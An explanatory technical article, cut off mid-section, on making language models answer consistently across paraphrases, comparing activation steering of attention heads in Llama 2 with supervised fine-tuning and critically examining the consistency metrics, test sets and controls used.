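# Model editing and activation steering for consistent language model answers, compared with supervised fine-tuning

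## What consistency means and the ways to improve it

A large language model continues a text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Its answer to a question often depends on how the question is phrased, although users expect it to depend only on what they ask. For example, a model may complete "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC and "Seinfeld premiered on" with ABC, although both prompts ask for the same fact and at least one of the completions must be wrong. Such a model lacks semantic consistency, which means giving the same answer to prompts that mean the same thing.

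Developers can try to make a model more consistent by retraining it on suitable examples, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They can also leave the weights alone and alter the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it runs. This is called activation steering, or sometimes model editing. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing*, compared the two approaches and found that changing the intermediate numbers took far less computing time but mostly gave worse results than retraining. How far this finding applies to other models and other kinds of inconsistency depends a good deal on how one defines and measures consistency.

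### Consistent and correct

The Seinfeld example comes from Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They call a model consistent if it makes non-contradictory predictions on sentences that paraphrase each other. This is a little looser than requiring identical predictions. Two different cities given as someone's birthplace would be a contradiction, but a city under one wording and its country under another would not. They tested consistency only on relations with a single right answer, because otherwise two different answers can both be correct, as when a model names Albania and then Bulgaria as a country that borders Greece.

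This definition doesn't require the answer to be true. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation, whatever the subject, and it is 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate. The large version of BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks, got 48.1% of the facts right under a standard wording and gave matching answers on 61.1% of paraphrase pairs, but it got only 29.5% of the facts right under every wording. An intervention that pushed BERT towards one stock answer for each relation would raise its consistency score but lower its accuracy, so any claim of improved consistency should include an accuracy figure.

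Accuracy and consistency do tend to go together, though. When BERT answered at least one wording of a query correctly, its answers agreed on 65.2% of paraphrase pairs, compared with 48.1% when it answered none correctly. A method that teaches a model the answers to a task will therefore probably make it more consistent on that task too, even if it doesn't address sensitivity to wording. This complicates comparisons with retraining, which can teach a model the answers.

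Consistency can mean more than giving the same answer to paraphrased questions. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research from 2019 to 2025 in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no commonly agreed definition. Some authors wrote one to suit their own experiment, some gave none, and some of the definitions contradict each other. Novikova and colleagues class semantic consistency as one of the kinds that follow a formal rule: f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same. Other kinds in this group include negational consistency (a model that affirms a statement should deny the opposite) and transitive consistency (a model that accepts "A implies B" and "B implies C" should accept "A implies C"). Looser notions, such as holding to the same moral values across situations, fall outside formal logic.

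Consistency across languages extends the paraphrase idea to translation. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) looked at facts that can have several valid answers, such as the nationality of a person with two passports. The same question in English and Bulgarian may then produce different answers that are both true. Such disagreement shows that the model's preference among valid answers shifts with the language.

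Under social pressure, the question stays the same but the user objects to the answer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses four types of objection: a plain statement that the answer seems wrong, a claim that an expert or source contradicts it, an expression of distress, and an appeal to what other people think. "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" gives no new reason, so the model ought to keep a correct answer. The appeal to an expert is less clear-cut, since a sensible person sometimes defers to one. Unlike a paraphrase, an objection also adds something to the conversation, so strict invariance is the wrong standard here. The study words each type of objection in five ways. Earlier work by the same researchers used one fixed sentence per type, so its results might have depended on those four sentences.

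Consistency of character applies to a whole conversation. A chatbot that starts out as a level-headed assistant may write like someone else many turns later. Because there is no reference answer to check, evaluators can only compare its later behaviour with its earlier behaviour.

### Three measures and their blind spots

For short answers, one can measure consistency by counting how many pairs of wordings get the same answer. Four wordings of a question make six pairs. If three wordings yield NBC and the fourth yields ABC, three of the six pairs agree, so consistency is 50%. Elazar and colleagues used this measure, but many later studies use less direct ones.

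One measure of consistency is the standard deviation of accuracy across prompt templates. A template is a fixed wording of the instruction, with a slot for each test question. If four templates give accuracies of 66, 66, 74 and 74%, the mean is 70%, each template is 4 points from it, and the standard deviation is 4 points. Yang and colleagues use this measure for classification tasks, and a lower value counts as more consistent.

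This measure compares total scores, so gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. Suppose one template gets questions 1 to 5 right on a ten-question test and another gets questions 6 to 10 right. Both score 50% and the standard deviation is zero, although the grade for every question has changed. The same thing happens with real models, to a lesser degree. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models questions from four benchmarks, both in the original wording and in paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks for equal meaning. They graded the factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compared the grade for the original wording with the most frequent grade across all wordings. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% by both methods, yet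 the grade differed on 23% of the questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points, while 14% of its grades changed.

Some reported sensitivity to wording is an artefact of grading. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to two grading methods. One was rigid answer matching, which marks a right answer wrong if it uses a synonym, and the other was scoring by the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answer options. This concern applies less to Faghih and colleagues, who had four language models grade the factual answers and accepted a grade only when at least three agreed. Model size also matters, as larger models in the Qwen 3 family were more consistent. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, paraphrases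 approved by a domain expert barely changed the average scores of eleven models. The estimated change stayed within the benchmark's margin for nine models, and the test was least precise for the other two. But these are averages again, and an average can stay steady while a fair number of individual answers switch between right and wrong.

Free-text answers need a different measure, because answers such as "NBC" and "It was on NBC" mean the same thing in different words. For mean pairwise cosine similarity, a separate model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, and places texts of similar meaning close together. The measure is the average cosine of the angle between two vectors, taken over every pair of answers. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If "NBC" is (1,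 0), "the NBC network" is (0.96, 0.28) and "ABC" is (0.6, 0.8), the three pairs have cosines of 0.96, 0.60 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.79.

That looks like a good score, even though one answer contradicts the other two. Texts on the same subject have similar embeddings whether or not they agree, and answers that name rival television networks are on the same subject. The score can also fall when a model only changes the length or style of a correct answer. A small rise in mean cosine similarity is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has also checked whether the answers conflict.

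The third measure suits models that do not always give the same answer even to the same prompt. One asks a question many times, counts the answers, and treats the shares as a probability distribution. The Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions P and Q is

JSD(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M) ), where M = ½ (P + Q).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of p·log(p/m) over all answers, p being an answer's share in the one distribution and m its share in the average M. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for distributions that share no answer. Take Boris Spassky, the chess champion, for whom both Russia and France are defensible answers to a question about citizenship. If ten English prompts give Russia eight times and France twice, and ten Spanish prompts give the reverse, M is an even split, each KL term is 0.278, and the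 distance is 0.53. (With natural logarithms it would be 0.44, so figures from different papers compare only if the base is the same.)

This number doesn't measure correctness, as Manev points out about his own use of it. It also depends on which answers are counted as the same. If "Catholicism" and "Christianity" are listed separately, they count as no closer than "Catholicism" and "Islam". Small samples also make the number noisy. A model evenly split between two answers can easily give them 6 to 4 in one batch of ten and 4 to 6 in the next, a distance of 0.17 in base 2 even though the underlying probabilities are the same. Manev drew ten answers per question at each of two randomness settings and found average distances between languages from 0.13, for Spanish and Swedish, to 0.28, for Bulgarian and Korean. The pattern held at both settings, which is good evidence that some language pairs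 and some kinds of fact diverge more than others, but weaker evidence for the absolute size of the smallest gaps.

### What happens inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and steering makes sense only with a rough picture of how one works. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that early steering experiments used, the vector has 1,600 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

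new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network.

Attention heads are parallel units that bring in information from other tokens, and a layer typically has dozens of them. The feed-forward network, often abbreviated MLP, processes each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state or activation, and the running sum carried from layer to layer is called the residual stream. Every component adds its output to this stream, so a vector that a researcher adds enters the calculation in the same way as the output of an attention head.

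In models that generate text, a token's hidden state can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. Only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt, and the model computes the probabilities of the next token from that token's final hidden state. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the last token's hidden state as a summary of the entire prompt. This is a convenient approximation, since the tokens the model generates can still draw directly on the earlier prompt tokens.

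### Changing the prompt or the weights

Novikova and colleagues found "surprisingly few approaches" that raise consistency. They divide these approaches into fine-tuning on equivalent inputs and methods that make a model's reasoning agree with its final answer. Neither group includes interventions on activations.

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. An instruction can tell the model whose point of view to take, or ask it to restate the question before answering. Faghih and colleagues had models write several paraphrases of the question and then give one answer that took them all into account. On SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers in six of seven models. GPT-3.5 rose from 9.2 to 12.3% correct, but its wrong answers also rose from 39.5 to 68.2%, because it declined far fewer questions. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 points with hardly any more errors. Restating the question therefore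 recovers some knowledge that the original wording didn't bring out, but in weaker models it also produces a lot of guessing.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts paired with desired responses and adjusts the model's weights step by step to make those responses more probable. To improve consistency, the developer includes several wordings of each prompt in the training set, all paired with the same response. Elazar and colleagues used a variant that directly penalises differing predictions on paraphrases. Fine-tuning needs data and computing time, and it can weaken abilities that the training examples do not cover. Developers can undo it only if they kept a copy of the old weights.

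Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights that fine-tuning has to train. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, which Manev used, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% of that. Removing the correction, called an adapter, restores the original model. Training is otherwise the same as in ordinary fine-tuning and still requires examples.

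Weight editing aims to change a model's behaviour without training on a large set of examples. Its best-known methods first locate the weights responsible for a behaviour and then change only those. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues concluded from causal experiments that GPT models store facts mainly in the feed-forward networks of the middle layers. Their method, ROME, rewrites a single fact there with a small (rank-one) change to one matrix, and its successor, MEMIT, handles many facts at once. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) summarises problems that later tests found with such edits. An edited model that names a new US president may still name the old president's son as the president's son. It can also revert to the old fact when a user expresses doubt or buries the question in a long prompt. Applying the reverse edit fails to restore the original model and can damage it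 badly. Weight editing is an unpromising remedy for inconsistency because the edits themselves hold under some wordings and fail under others.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Activation steering leaves every weight as it is. While the model runs, a few lines of code take the hidden state h at a chosen place and replace it with

h′ = h + αv.

Here v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, sets how much of it to add. Setting α = 0 immediately restores the original model. The user has to choose the layer, the token positions and α, and the method depends on finding a v that corresponds to the desired behaviour.

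In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) obtained v from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Their method, Activation Addition (ActAdd), runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", records the hidden states at one layer, and subtracts the "Hate" states from the "Love" states. When the model continued "I hate you because", adding a multiple of this difference changed the continuation from an insult to a declaration of love. The method needs no training. Its weakness is that two prompts differ in many ways, and the vector contains all of those differences.

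Contrastive activation addition (CAA) deals with this by averaging. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of two-option questions, most of them from existing test sets and some generated by GPT-4, in which one option shows the behaviour and the other its opposite. They ran each question twice, once ending in the letter of each option, and took the hidden state at that letter. The steering vector is the mean difference over the whole set D:

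v = (1/|D|) Σ [ a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻) ],

where a(p, c⁺) is the activation for question p followed by the answer that shows the behaviour and a(p, c⁻) the activation for the same question with the opposite answer. Within a pair only the letter changes, so the content of the question largely cancels, and averaging over many pairs washes out much of what is peculiar to any one of them. Panickssery and colleagues add v at every token position after the user's prompt, where ActAdd adds it near the beginning of the text. They kept α within a limited range because larger values made the writing visibly worse. Other methods take v from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into more interpretable parts.

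*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares all these approaches by criteria such as resource use, reliability and ease of reversal. It rates steering highly because steering uses few resources, is targeted and can be reversed, but finds weaker guarantees about a steered model's general behaviour. One reason is that activations encode many concepts on top of one another, so a vector meant for one behaviour can disturb another. The ratings are based on published results, not new experiments, and the paper describes them as indicative.

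The method that Yang and colleagues compared with fine-tuning is activation steering, judged by what it does to the model, although they call it model editing and place it in the same locate-then-edit family as ROME. It changes no stored weights. For each of a small number of model components, mostly attention heads, they compute a constant vector b as the difference between two average activations, and replace the component's output h with h + α·b. This is the steering formula with b in place of v, applied to individual heads, whereas CAA applies it to the whole residual stream. Scialanga and colleagues also present a method that alters activations as knowledge editing. The distinction between editing and steering is small in any case, because a constant added at every position could also be stored in the model file as a bias term. Turner and colleagues themselves liken their steering vectors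 to "virtual bias terms".

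## Editing attention heads in Llama 2, and the comparison with fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues based their edit on *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), a method for making models more truthful. Li, Patel and colleagues looked for attention heads in LLaMA-7B whose output differs between true and false answers, then shifted the output of the best 48 towards the average for true answers. Using only 5% of the questions in TruthfulQA, they raised the model's score for being both truthful and informative from 30.5 to 43.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same share of questions reached 36.1%, and worked examples in the prompt reached 49.5%. Steering beat fine-tuning in that test, but when Yang and colleagues adapted the method to improve consistency, fine-tuning gave the more accurate model on four of five tasks.

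### How the edit works

The study used the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which Meta released in 2023. Each of its 32 layers has 32 attention heads and one feed-forward network, which makes 1,056 components that one could edit.

They built three classification datasets from older ones. The task in RobustSST2 is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and in RobustMRPC it is to decide whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing. RobustBOOLQ consists of yes/no questions. For each task, GPT-4 reworded the instruction 30 times, while the review sentence, sentence pair or question stayed the same. They used 24 of the wordings to build the edit and kept six for testing.

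The open-answer questions come from two categories, sports and capitals, of a dataset in *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* by Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023). People wrote seven wordings of each question by hand because automatic paraphrases sometimes change the meaning. For example, asking "Who is the vocalist of 'Perfect'?" is different from asking who composed it.

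The edit needs pairs of prompts that word the same training item differently. An item with 24 wordings gives 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. The unedited model answers both prompts in a pair, and the pair is labeled c = 1 if the answers match and c = 0 if they don't, so labeling doesn't require knowing the right answer. For open answers, GPT-4 decides whether they match. Yang and colleagues sampled 250 pairs with each label for every task.

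They then trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on each component's activations to choose which components to edit. For a pair (p, q), they took the component's output at the last token of p and at the last token of q and joined the two vectors end to end. The probe learned to predict c from the joined vector. They trained the probes on 400 of the pairs, tested them on the other 100, and edited the K components with the most accurate probes. Probes in the early layers did no better than guessing. The accurate probes were between layers 11 and 32, and most of the edited components were attention heads.

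With 100 test pairs, luck has some influence on this ranking. A probe that guesses at random has a nearly 3% chance of getting 60 or more pairs right, so about 30 of 1,056 such probes would do so. For comparison, the best K was 25. The high-ranking heads cluster in the later layers, which random guessing would not produce, so the ranking does contain information, but a few of the chosen heads may have been selected by chance.

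There is also a limit to what a linear probe can detect in a pair. It computes a weighted sum,

s = w·h(p) + u·h(q) + constant,

where h(p) and h(q) are the component's outputs for the two prompts and w and u are the weights that the probe learns. This amounts to one score for p plus one score for q. Suppose a head outputs +1 when the model is about to answer "yes" and −1 when it is about to answer "no". The answers match for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) and clash for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and no choice of w and u puts the first two on one side and the last two on the other. A linear probe therefore can't compare the two answers. It can learn that some prompts are of a kind that tends to turn up in clashing pairs, such as lukewarm reviews on which the model wavers. The heads with accurate probes probably track something like how clear-cut an item is.

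The vector for each chosen component is

b = (mean output over consistent prompts) − (mean output over all prompts),

and the edit adds it with a strength of α = 5. Because half of the sampled pairs are consistent, the mean over all prompts lies about midway between the consistent mean and the inconsistent mean. So b is roughly half the distance between those two, and the edit moves every output by about two and a half times that distance. If some entry of a head's output averages 0.4 for consistent prompts and 0.2 for inconsistent ones, b is 0.1 there and the edit adds 0.5. This takes a typical inconsistent prompt from 0.2 to 0.7, well past the consistent average. (The α of 15 in the truthfulness work is not on the same scale, because Li and colleagues also multiply by the standard deviation of the activations.)

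If consistent prompts are mostly the clear-cut ones, this shift moves the model's state on each prompt towards its state on easy items. That would help explain how the edit can raise accuracy without using correct answers. But the vector is the same whichever answer is right, which limits what it can correct.

### Editing and fine-tuning on five tasks

For comparison, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 500 examples per task, the same number used for the edit. The training data contained reworded instructions and the correct answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the consistency score in brackets. This score is the standard deviation across templates for the first three tasks (lower is better) and the mean cosine similarity for the two PopQA tasks (higher is better). The last two columns give the editing gain as a share of the fine-tuning gain.

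| Task | Unedited | Edited | Fine-tuned | Share of accuracy gain | Share of consistency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMRPC | 67.15 (5.36) | 68.62 (4.47) | 80.14 (2.40) | 11% | 30% |
| RobustSST2 | 85.66 (4.88) | 89.90 (4.54) | 91.39 (1.94) | 74% | 12% |
| RobustBOOLQ | 46.40 (10.55) | 57.50 (5.10) | 81.80 (3.87) | 31% | 82% |
| PopQA sport | 50.83 (0.79) | 53.20 (0.80) | 74.03 (0.95) | 10% | 6% |
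| PopQA capital | 73.33 (0.73) | 74.36 (0.77) | 70.89 (0.91) | fine-tuning lost accuracy | 22% |

Editing improved all ten scores, but often by very little, and fine-tuning gave the more consistent model on every task. How much of fine-tuning's gain editing achieved also differed a good deal between accuracy and consistency. On film reviews, editing achieved three quarters of the accuracy gain but only an eighth of the gain in consistency, which the edit was meant to improve. On the yes/no questions, it achieved a larger share of the consistency gain than of the accuracy gain.

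On capitals, fine-tuning raised consistency from 0.73 to 0.91 but lowered accuracy by 2.44 points. Editing raised both scores slightly, so the edited model is the better choice when accuracy matters most.

Some of the rise in cosine similarity may come from format, since the score is sensitive to the length and style of answers. Rabinovich and colleagues found that even "politician" and "german politician" score only 0.70. Fine-tuning on short reference answers would remove much of that variation. It could also lower accuracy under Rabinovich and colleagues' grading, which counts an answer as correct if it contains a reference answer anywhere, so long answers have more chances to match. If the capitals were graded this way, shorter answers might account for part of the 2.44 points.

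Editing took 0.10 to 0.14 GPU hours per task, or six to eight minutes, while fine-tuning took 1.68 to 2.80 hours, which is 12 to 23 times as long. Editing therefore saves less than three GPU hours per task, and a developer does this work only once. The saving would matter to someone who has hundreds of tasks or has to repeat the work for every new version of a model. The ratio also depends on the fine-tuning recipe, and Yang and colleagues do not state how many passes they made over the data, or whether they trained all the weights or only a small adapter.

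They also edited a model that they had already fine-tuned. On RobustSST2, accuracy rose from 91.39% to 91.51%, which is one more correct answer out of 872, and the spread across templates fell from 1.94 to 1.91 points. On RobustBOOLQ, accuracy stayed at 81.80% and the spread fell from 3.87 to 3.63 points. They take this as a sign that a two-stage approach has potential, but gains this small are indistinguishable from zero. Fine-tuning seems to have left little for this kind of edit to correct.

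### Problems with the test sets

Several of the smaller differences in the table amount to only a few test items. On RobustMRPC, the edited model answered 280 of 408 items correctly, compared with 274 before the edit. A net gain of six would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the edit corrected six answers and made no correct answers wrong.

The edited Llama 2 may also have got its score simply by saying "yes" more often, rather than by judging paraphrases better. RobustMRPC has as many items as the standard development set of MRPC, and *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists 68.4% of that set as positive, meaning that the two sentences are paraphrases. If RobustMRPC has the same items, a program that always answers "yes" would get 279 right, one fewer than the edited model. *GLUE* (2018), the benchmark collection that includes MRPC, adds a second measure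 to accuracy because of this imbalance. Yang and colleagues report only accuracy, and a count of the "yes" and "no" answers would show which explanation is right.

The gain on film reviews doesn't have this problem. According to *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning* (2022), the evaluation set for SST-2 contains 444 positive and 428 negative reviews, so a model that gave every review the same label would score about 50%. The edited model got 784 right and the unedited one 747, an improvement of 37 that is much harder to attribute to chance.

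The unedited model scored strangely low on the yes/no questions in RobustBOOLQ, at 46.40%, and the edited model scored 57.50%. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *BoolQ*, the source of these questions, that always giving the more common answer scores 62%. Both models did worse than that, assuming the 1,000 test questions have a similar balance. Yet Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, measured 77.4% on ordinary BoolQ for the base version of the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, without any training on the task. The chat model may have failed to give a plain "yes" or "no" under some instructions, or the choice of test items may have lowered its score. In either case, much of the 35-point gain from fine-tuning probably comes from restoring an ability the model already had.

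The choice of test items depended on the unedited model's answers. Yang and colleagues ran that model on each item under the six held-out wordings. If all six gave the same answer, they picked one wording at random. If the answers differed, they picked one wording for each distinct answer. For example, if the model classifies a review correctly under five wordings and wrongly under one, its true success rate on that review is 83%. But the review enters the test twice, once with a wording that works and once with the wording that fails, so the model scores 50% on it. A change to the model that altered which wording fails, without making failures rarer, would raise the score on such items.

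In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used one model to remove the easy items from a test set and then compared the scores of 18 models. Filtering lowered every model's score, with a disproportionate drop for models built on the same base as the filtering model. In the Llama 2 comparison, the unedited model selected the test items. The edited model differs less from it than the fine-tuned model does, so the selection may have favored fine-tuning over editing. The effect can't have been very strong on RobustMRPC, since adding random vectors to the same components lowered the score there.

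It is also unclear how many disputed items entered the test more than once. Under the stated rule, there should be more test cases than items if the model gives different answers to any item. But the datasets have 408 and 872 cases, the same numbers as the original evaluation sets.

The spread across templates has a problem of its own. Every accuracy that Yang and colleagues report for RobustMRPC corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 408, and every one for RobustSST2 to a whole number out of 872. This suggests that they scored each case once, under a single wording. If so, the six templates faced different items, about 68 each on RobustMRPC, and some templates got easier items than others. For a model that is right 67% of the time, the standard deviation from this alone is

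√(0.67 × 0.33 / 68) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 points. The unedited model's spread was 5.36. All of the apparent sensitivity to wording on that task could therefore be sampling noise, and the drop to 4.47 would then mean nothing. The same calculation gives about 2.9 points of noise on RobustSST2, where the spread was 4.88 before the edit and 4.54 after it. On RobustBOOLQ it gives 3.9 points, compared with 10.55 before and 5.10 after. This last fall is the only one of the three that stands out from the noise, and it is the best evidence in the study that editing heads can make a model less sensitive to the wording of an instruction.

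A better measure would run every wording on every item. *RoParQ* (2025), a later test of robustness to paraphrase, does this with three wordings per question. For each question, it takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the wordings, then averages these deviations over all questions. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of that average, so an average deviation of 0.25 gives a score of 2 and 0.125 gives 3. Since every wording is tested on the same questions, an easy batch can't favour one wording. Computing the deviation separately for each question also prevents a gain on one question from cancelling a loss on another.

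The PopQA tests seem to use every wording of every question. Rabinovich and colleagues list 547 sport questions and 645 capital questions, each in seven wordings, which makes 3,829 and 4,515 prompts, exactly the numbers of test cases. That leaves no questions for training, and Yang and colleagues do not explain where their 500 training examples came from. If they drew them at random from the same sport prompts, the fine-tuned model would have seen the answers to around 340 of the 547 questions, and its rise from 50.83% to 74.03% would partly reflect memorized answers. This remains possible for sport, but the model became less accurate on capitals, which should not have happened if it had seen many of those answers.

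### Strength, number of components and random controls

Yang and colleagues tried six values of K from 5 to 55 on RobustSST2 and got the highest accuracy by editing 25 components. Accuracy declined from 35 upwards, and they warn that too much editing can make the model collapse. If they chose K from this sweep, the 89.90% for that task is slightly inflated by picking the best of six results on the test data.

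For the strength α they report five values. The unedited model had an accuracy of 85.66% and a spread of 4.88 points.

| α | Accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.90 | 4.54 |
| 3 | 89.90 | 2.98 |
| 5 | 89.90 | 4.54 |
| 7 | 88.53 | 5.09 |
| 9 | 83.48 | 7.50 |

The paper concludes that the edit improves both accuracy and consistency for any α from 1 to 7. This doesn't match its reported results at α = 7, where accuracy is still higher than without the edit but the spread is also larger. At α = 9, both are worse than without the edit. A user who tuned α by accuracy alone could end up with a less consistent model without noticing.

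The results for α = 1 and α = 5 are identical to the second decimal. A fivefold change in strength should alter at least a few of the 872 answers, and the spread at α = 3 differs from both, so one of the two lines is probably a copying error. If the figures for α = 1 are wrong, we don't know how a weak edit behaves. The model was most consistent at α = 3, but the main experiments use α = 5, which suggests that the strength was not tuned on the test results.

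Two tests on RobustMRPC replaced parts of the edit with random substitutes. Editing the same number of randomly chosen components lowered accuracy from 67.15% to 61.51% and doubled the spread to 10.86 points. Keeping the original components but adding vectors with normally distributed random entries gave 64.46% accuracy and a spread of 6.20 points.

These controls rule out the possibility that just any change to these heads would have helped, but they don't show that the vector b represents consistency. Each head outputs 128 numbers, and a random vector in that many dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction that carries meaning in the model, so it is easy to outperform. A vector that made the model answer "yes" more often would probably outperform it too, and could score about as well as the edit on this dataset. A stricter control would compute a vector the same way as b but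 from shuffled consistency labels, then scale it to b's length. Another would use a direction with a known different meaning, such as "yes" minus "no".

The length of the random vectors also matters, since a longer vector does more damage. Yang and colleagues don't state how many random vectors they drew or how their lengths compared with those of the real ones. In the truthfulness work, Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison by searching for the best strength separately for each kind of direction. Their random direction then did no harm, scoring 31.2% against 30.5% for the unmodified model, but the difference between average activations still scored much higher, at 42.3%. This result concerns truthfulness, though, where the effect was much larger than six answers.

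*LF-Steering* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, provides another check on whether locating heads helps. It tests two simpler steering methods on the same five datasets, both of which add a single vector to the whole output of one layer. Activation Addition, which takes its vector from one contrasting pair of prompts, reached 57.31% on the sport questions, four points more than the head edit, but only 49.50% on RobustMRPC, with a spread of 17.44 points. Contrastive activation addition, which averages over many pairs, reached 75.03% on capitals, compared with 74.36% for the head edit, but scored lower than the head edit on film reviews and yes/no questions. Its score on RobustMRPC was 68.38% (279 out of 408), exactly what always answering "yes" would score. Editing individual heads gave steadier results than the single-pair method but was not consistently more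 accurate than steering a whole layer.

Yang and colleagues also checked the model edited for RobustMRPC for side effects, using 500 examples from each of four unrelated datasets. Accuracy rose from 70.00% to 70.20% on classifying news and from 88.60% to 89.40% on a different set of film reviews. Two summarisation scores moved by about 0.2 points, one up and one down. The edit evidently did no serious harm, but it had also changed little on RobustMRPC. They didn't test the fine-tuned model on these datasets, so their results don't show whether editing has milder side effects than fine-tuning, a common argument for editing.

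Other evidence on the side effects of steering conflicts. Li and colleagues found that their truthfulness vectors slightly improved LLaMA-7B's scores on three general knowledge tests. When Yin and colleagues applied the same method to the chat version of Llama 2, its average score on the same tests fell from about 60% to 56.9%. A LoRA adapter trained on the same truthfulness data lowered it less, to 58.8%.

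### Training on answers or on agreement

In the main comparison, fine-tuning changed the model's weights and the edit changed its activations, but the two methods also used different information. Fine-tuning trained the model on correct answers, so it could teach the task itself as well as raise consistency. The edit used only labels for whether answers agreed across wordings, and it computed its vectors in a single step as a difference between averages. Part of the gap in the table comes from this difference in information rather than from the choice between activations and weights.

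LoFiT, a method by Yin and colleagues, helps separate these factors. Like the edit, it freezes the original weights and adds a constant vector to the outputs of a few attention heads, but it learns the vectors by gradient descent from correct answers, as fine-tuning does. To choose the heads, it first trains a scaling factor for every head in the model and keeps the heads whose factors changed most. It then discards the factors and trains the vectors.

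Yin and colleagues tested LoFiT on three tasks with at most 500 training examples each: TruthfulQA, questions that require reasoning from an altered fact (MQuAKE), and puzzles about family relationships (CLUTRR). On Llama 2 7B they also ran inference-time intervention, the method that Yang and colleagues adapted, which averaged 45.4% over the three tasks with 32 heads chosen by probes. When they trained the vectors instead, the average was 72.5% with heads chosen the same way, 68.8% with 32 heads picked at random, and 73.7% with LoFiT's own choice of heads. On these tasks, training the vectors made far more difference than changing which heads received them.

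Inference-time intervention also uses labels for right and wrong answers. So these labels alone don't close the gap, at least when they are used only to compute an average, and most of the improvement came from training the vectors. A LoRA adapter, which changes the weights, averaged 72.6% on these tasks (counting two different scores for TruthfulQA), and LoFiT with 96 heads averaged 74.1%. LoFiT trained about 12,000 parameters and LoRA 4.19 million. On four more conventional tasks, including BoolQ, LoRA scored slightly higher, at 62.0% compared with 60.7% for LoFiT.

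Adding constants to activations is therefore unlikely to be why the Llama 2 edit fell behind fine-tuning. A constant vector can apparently do almost as well as an adapter if it is trained. But trained vectors lose some of the edit's advantages because they need correct answers and a training run, although they are still small and easy to remove. The results also concern only accuracy, because Yin and colleagues did not test the same question in several wordings. Isolating the effect on consistency would require training such vectors on the datasets of Yang and colleagues, and also fine-tuning the weights on agreement labels without any correct answers. Elazar and colleagues did the latter kind of fine-tuning on BERT, using a penalty for differing predictions.

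All the consistency results here come from a single model that is now old. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares steering with supervised fine-tuning on newer models of similar size. The task is logical reasoning in which a statement's believability should not affect the verdict, and the score penalises models when it does. In English, steering scored 94.99 and fine-tuning 98.57 with Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 98.25 and 98.78 with Gemma-2-9B. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for the methods to differ, so the results for languages with little training data are more informative. In those languages, fine-tuning led by 4.8 points with Qwen and by only 0.3 with Gemma, although both models scored below 80.

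## Steering sparse autoencoder features instead of whole activations

A single attention head usually carries information about several unrelated things, so the head edit can't shift one of them without shifting the others. Single entries of an activation, called neurons, have the same problem, known as polysemanticity. In January 2025, Yang and colleagues released LF-Steering to avoid this problem. It breaks a layer's activation down into a much larger number of features, each of which ideally stands for one thing, and strengthens only those that seem to matter for consistency. This gave much higher accuracy than the head edit on two of the five datasets but made little difference on the other three.

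### How a sparse autoencoder works

A model can store more features in an activation than the activation has entries, because each feature can have its own direction. For example, a model might use the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) in an activation with two entries. The activation (1.6, 1.2) can then be written as a mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), or as exactly 2 × (0.8, 0.6), which can't be seen from either entry alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to describe each activation with as few of these directions as possible.

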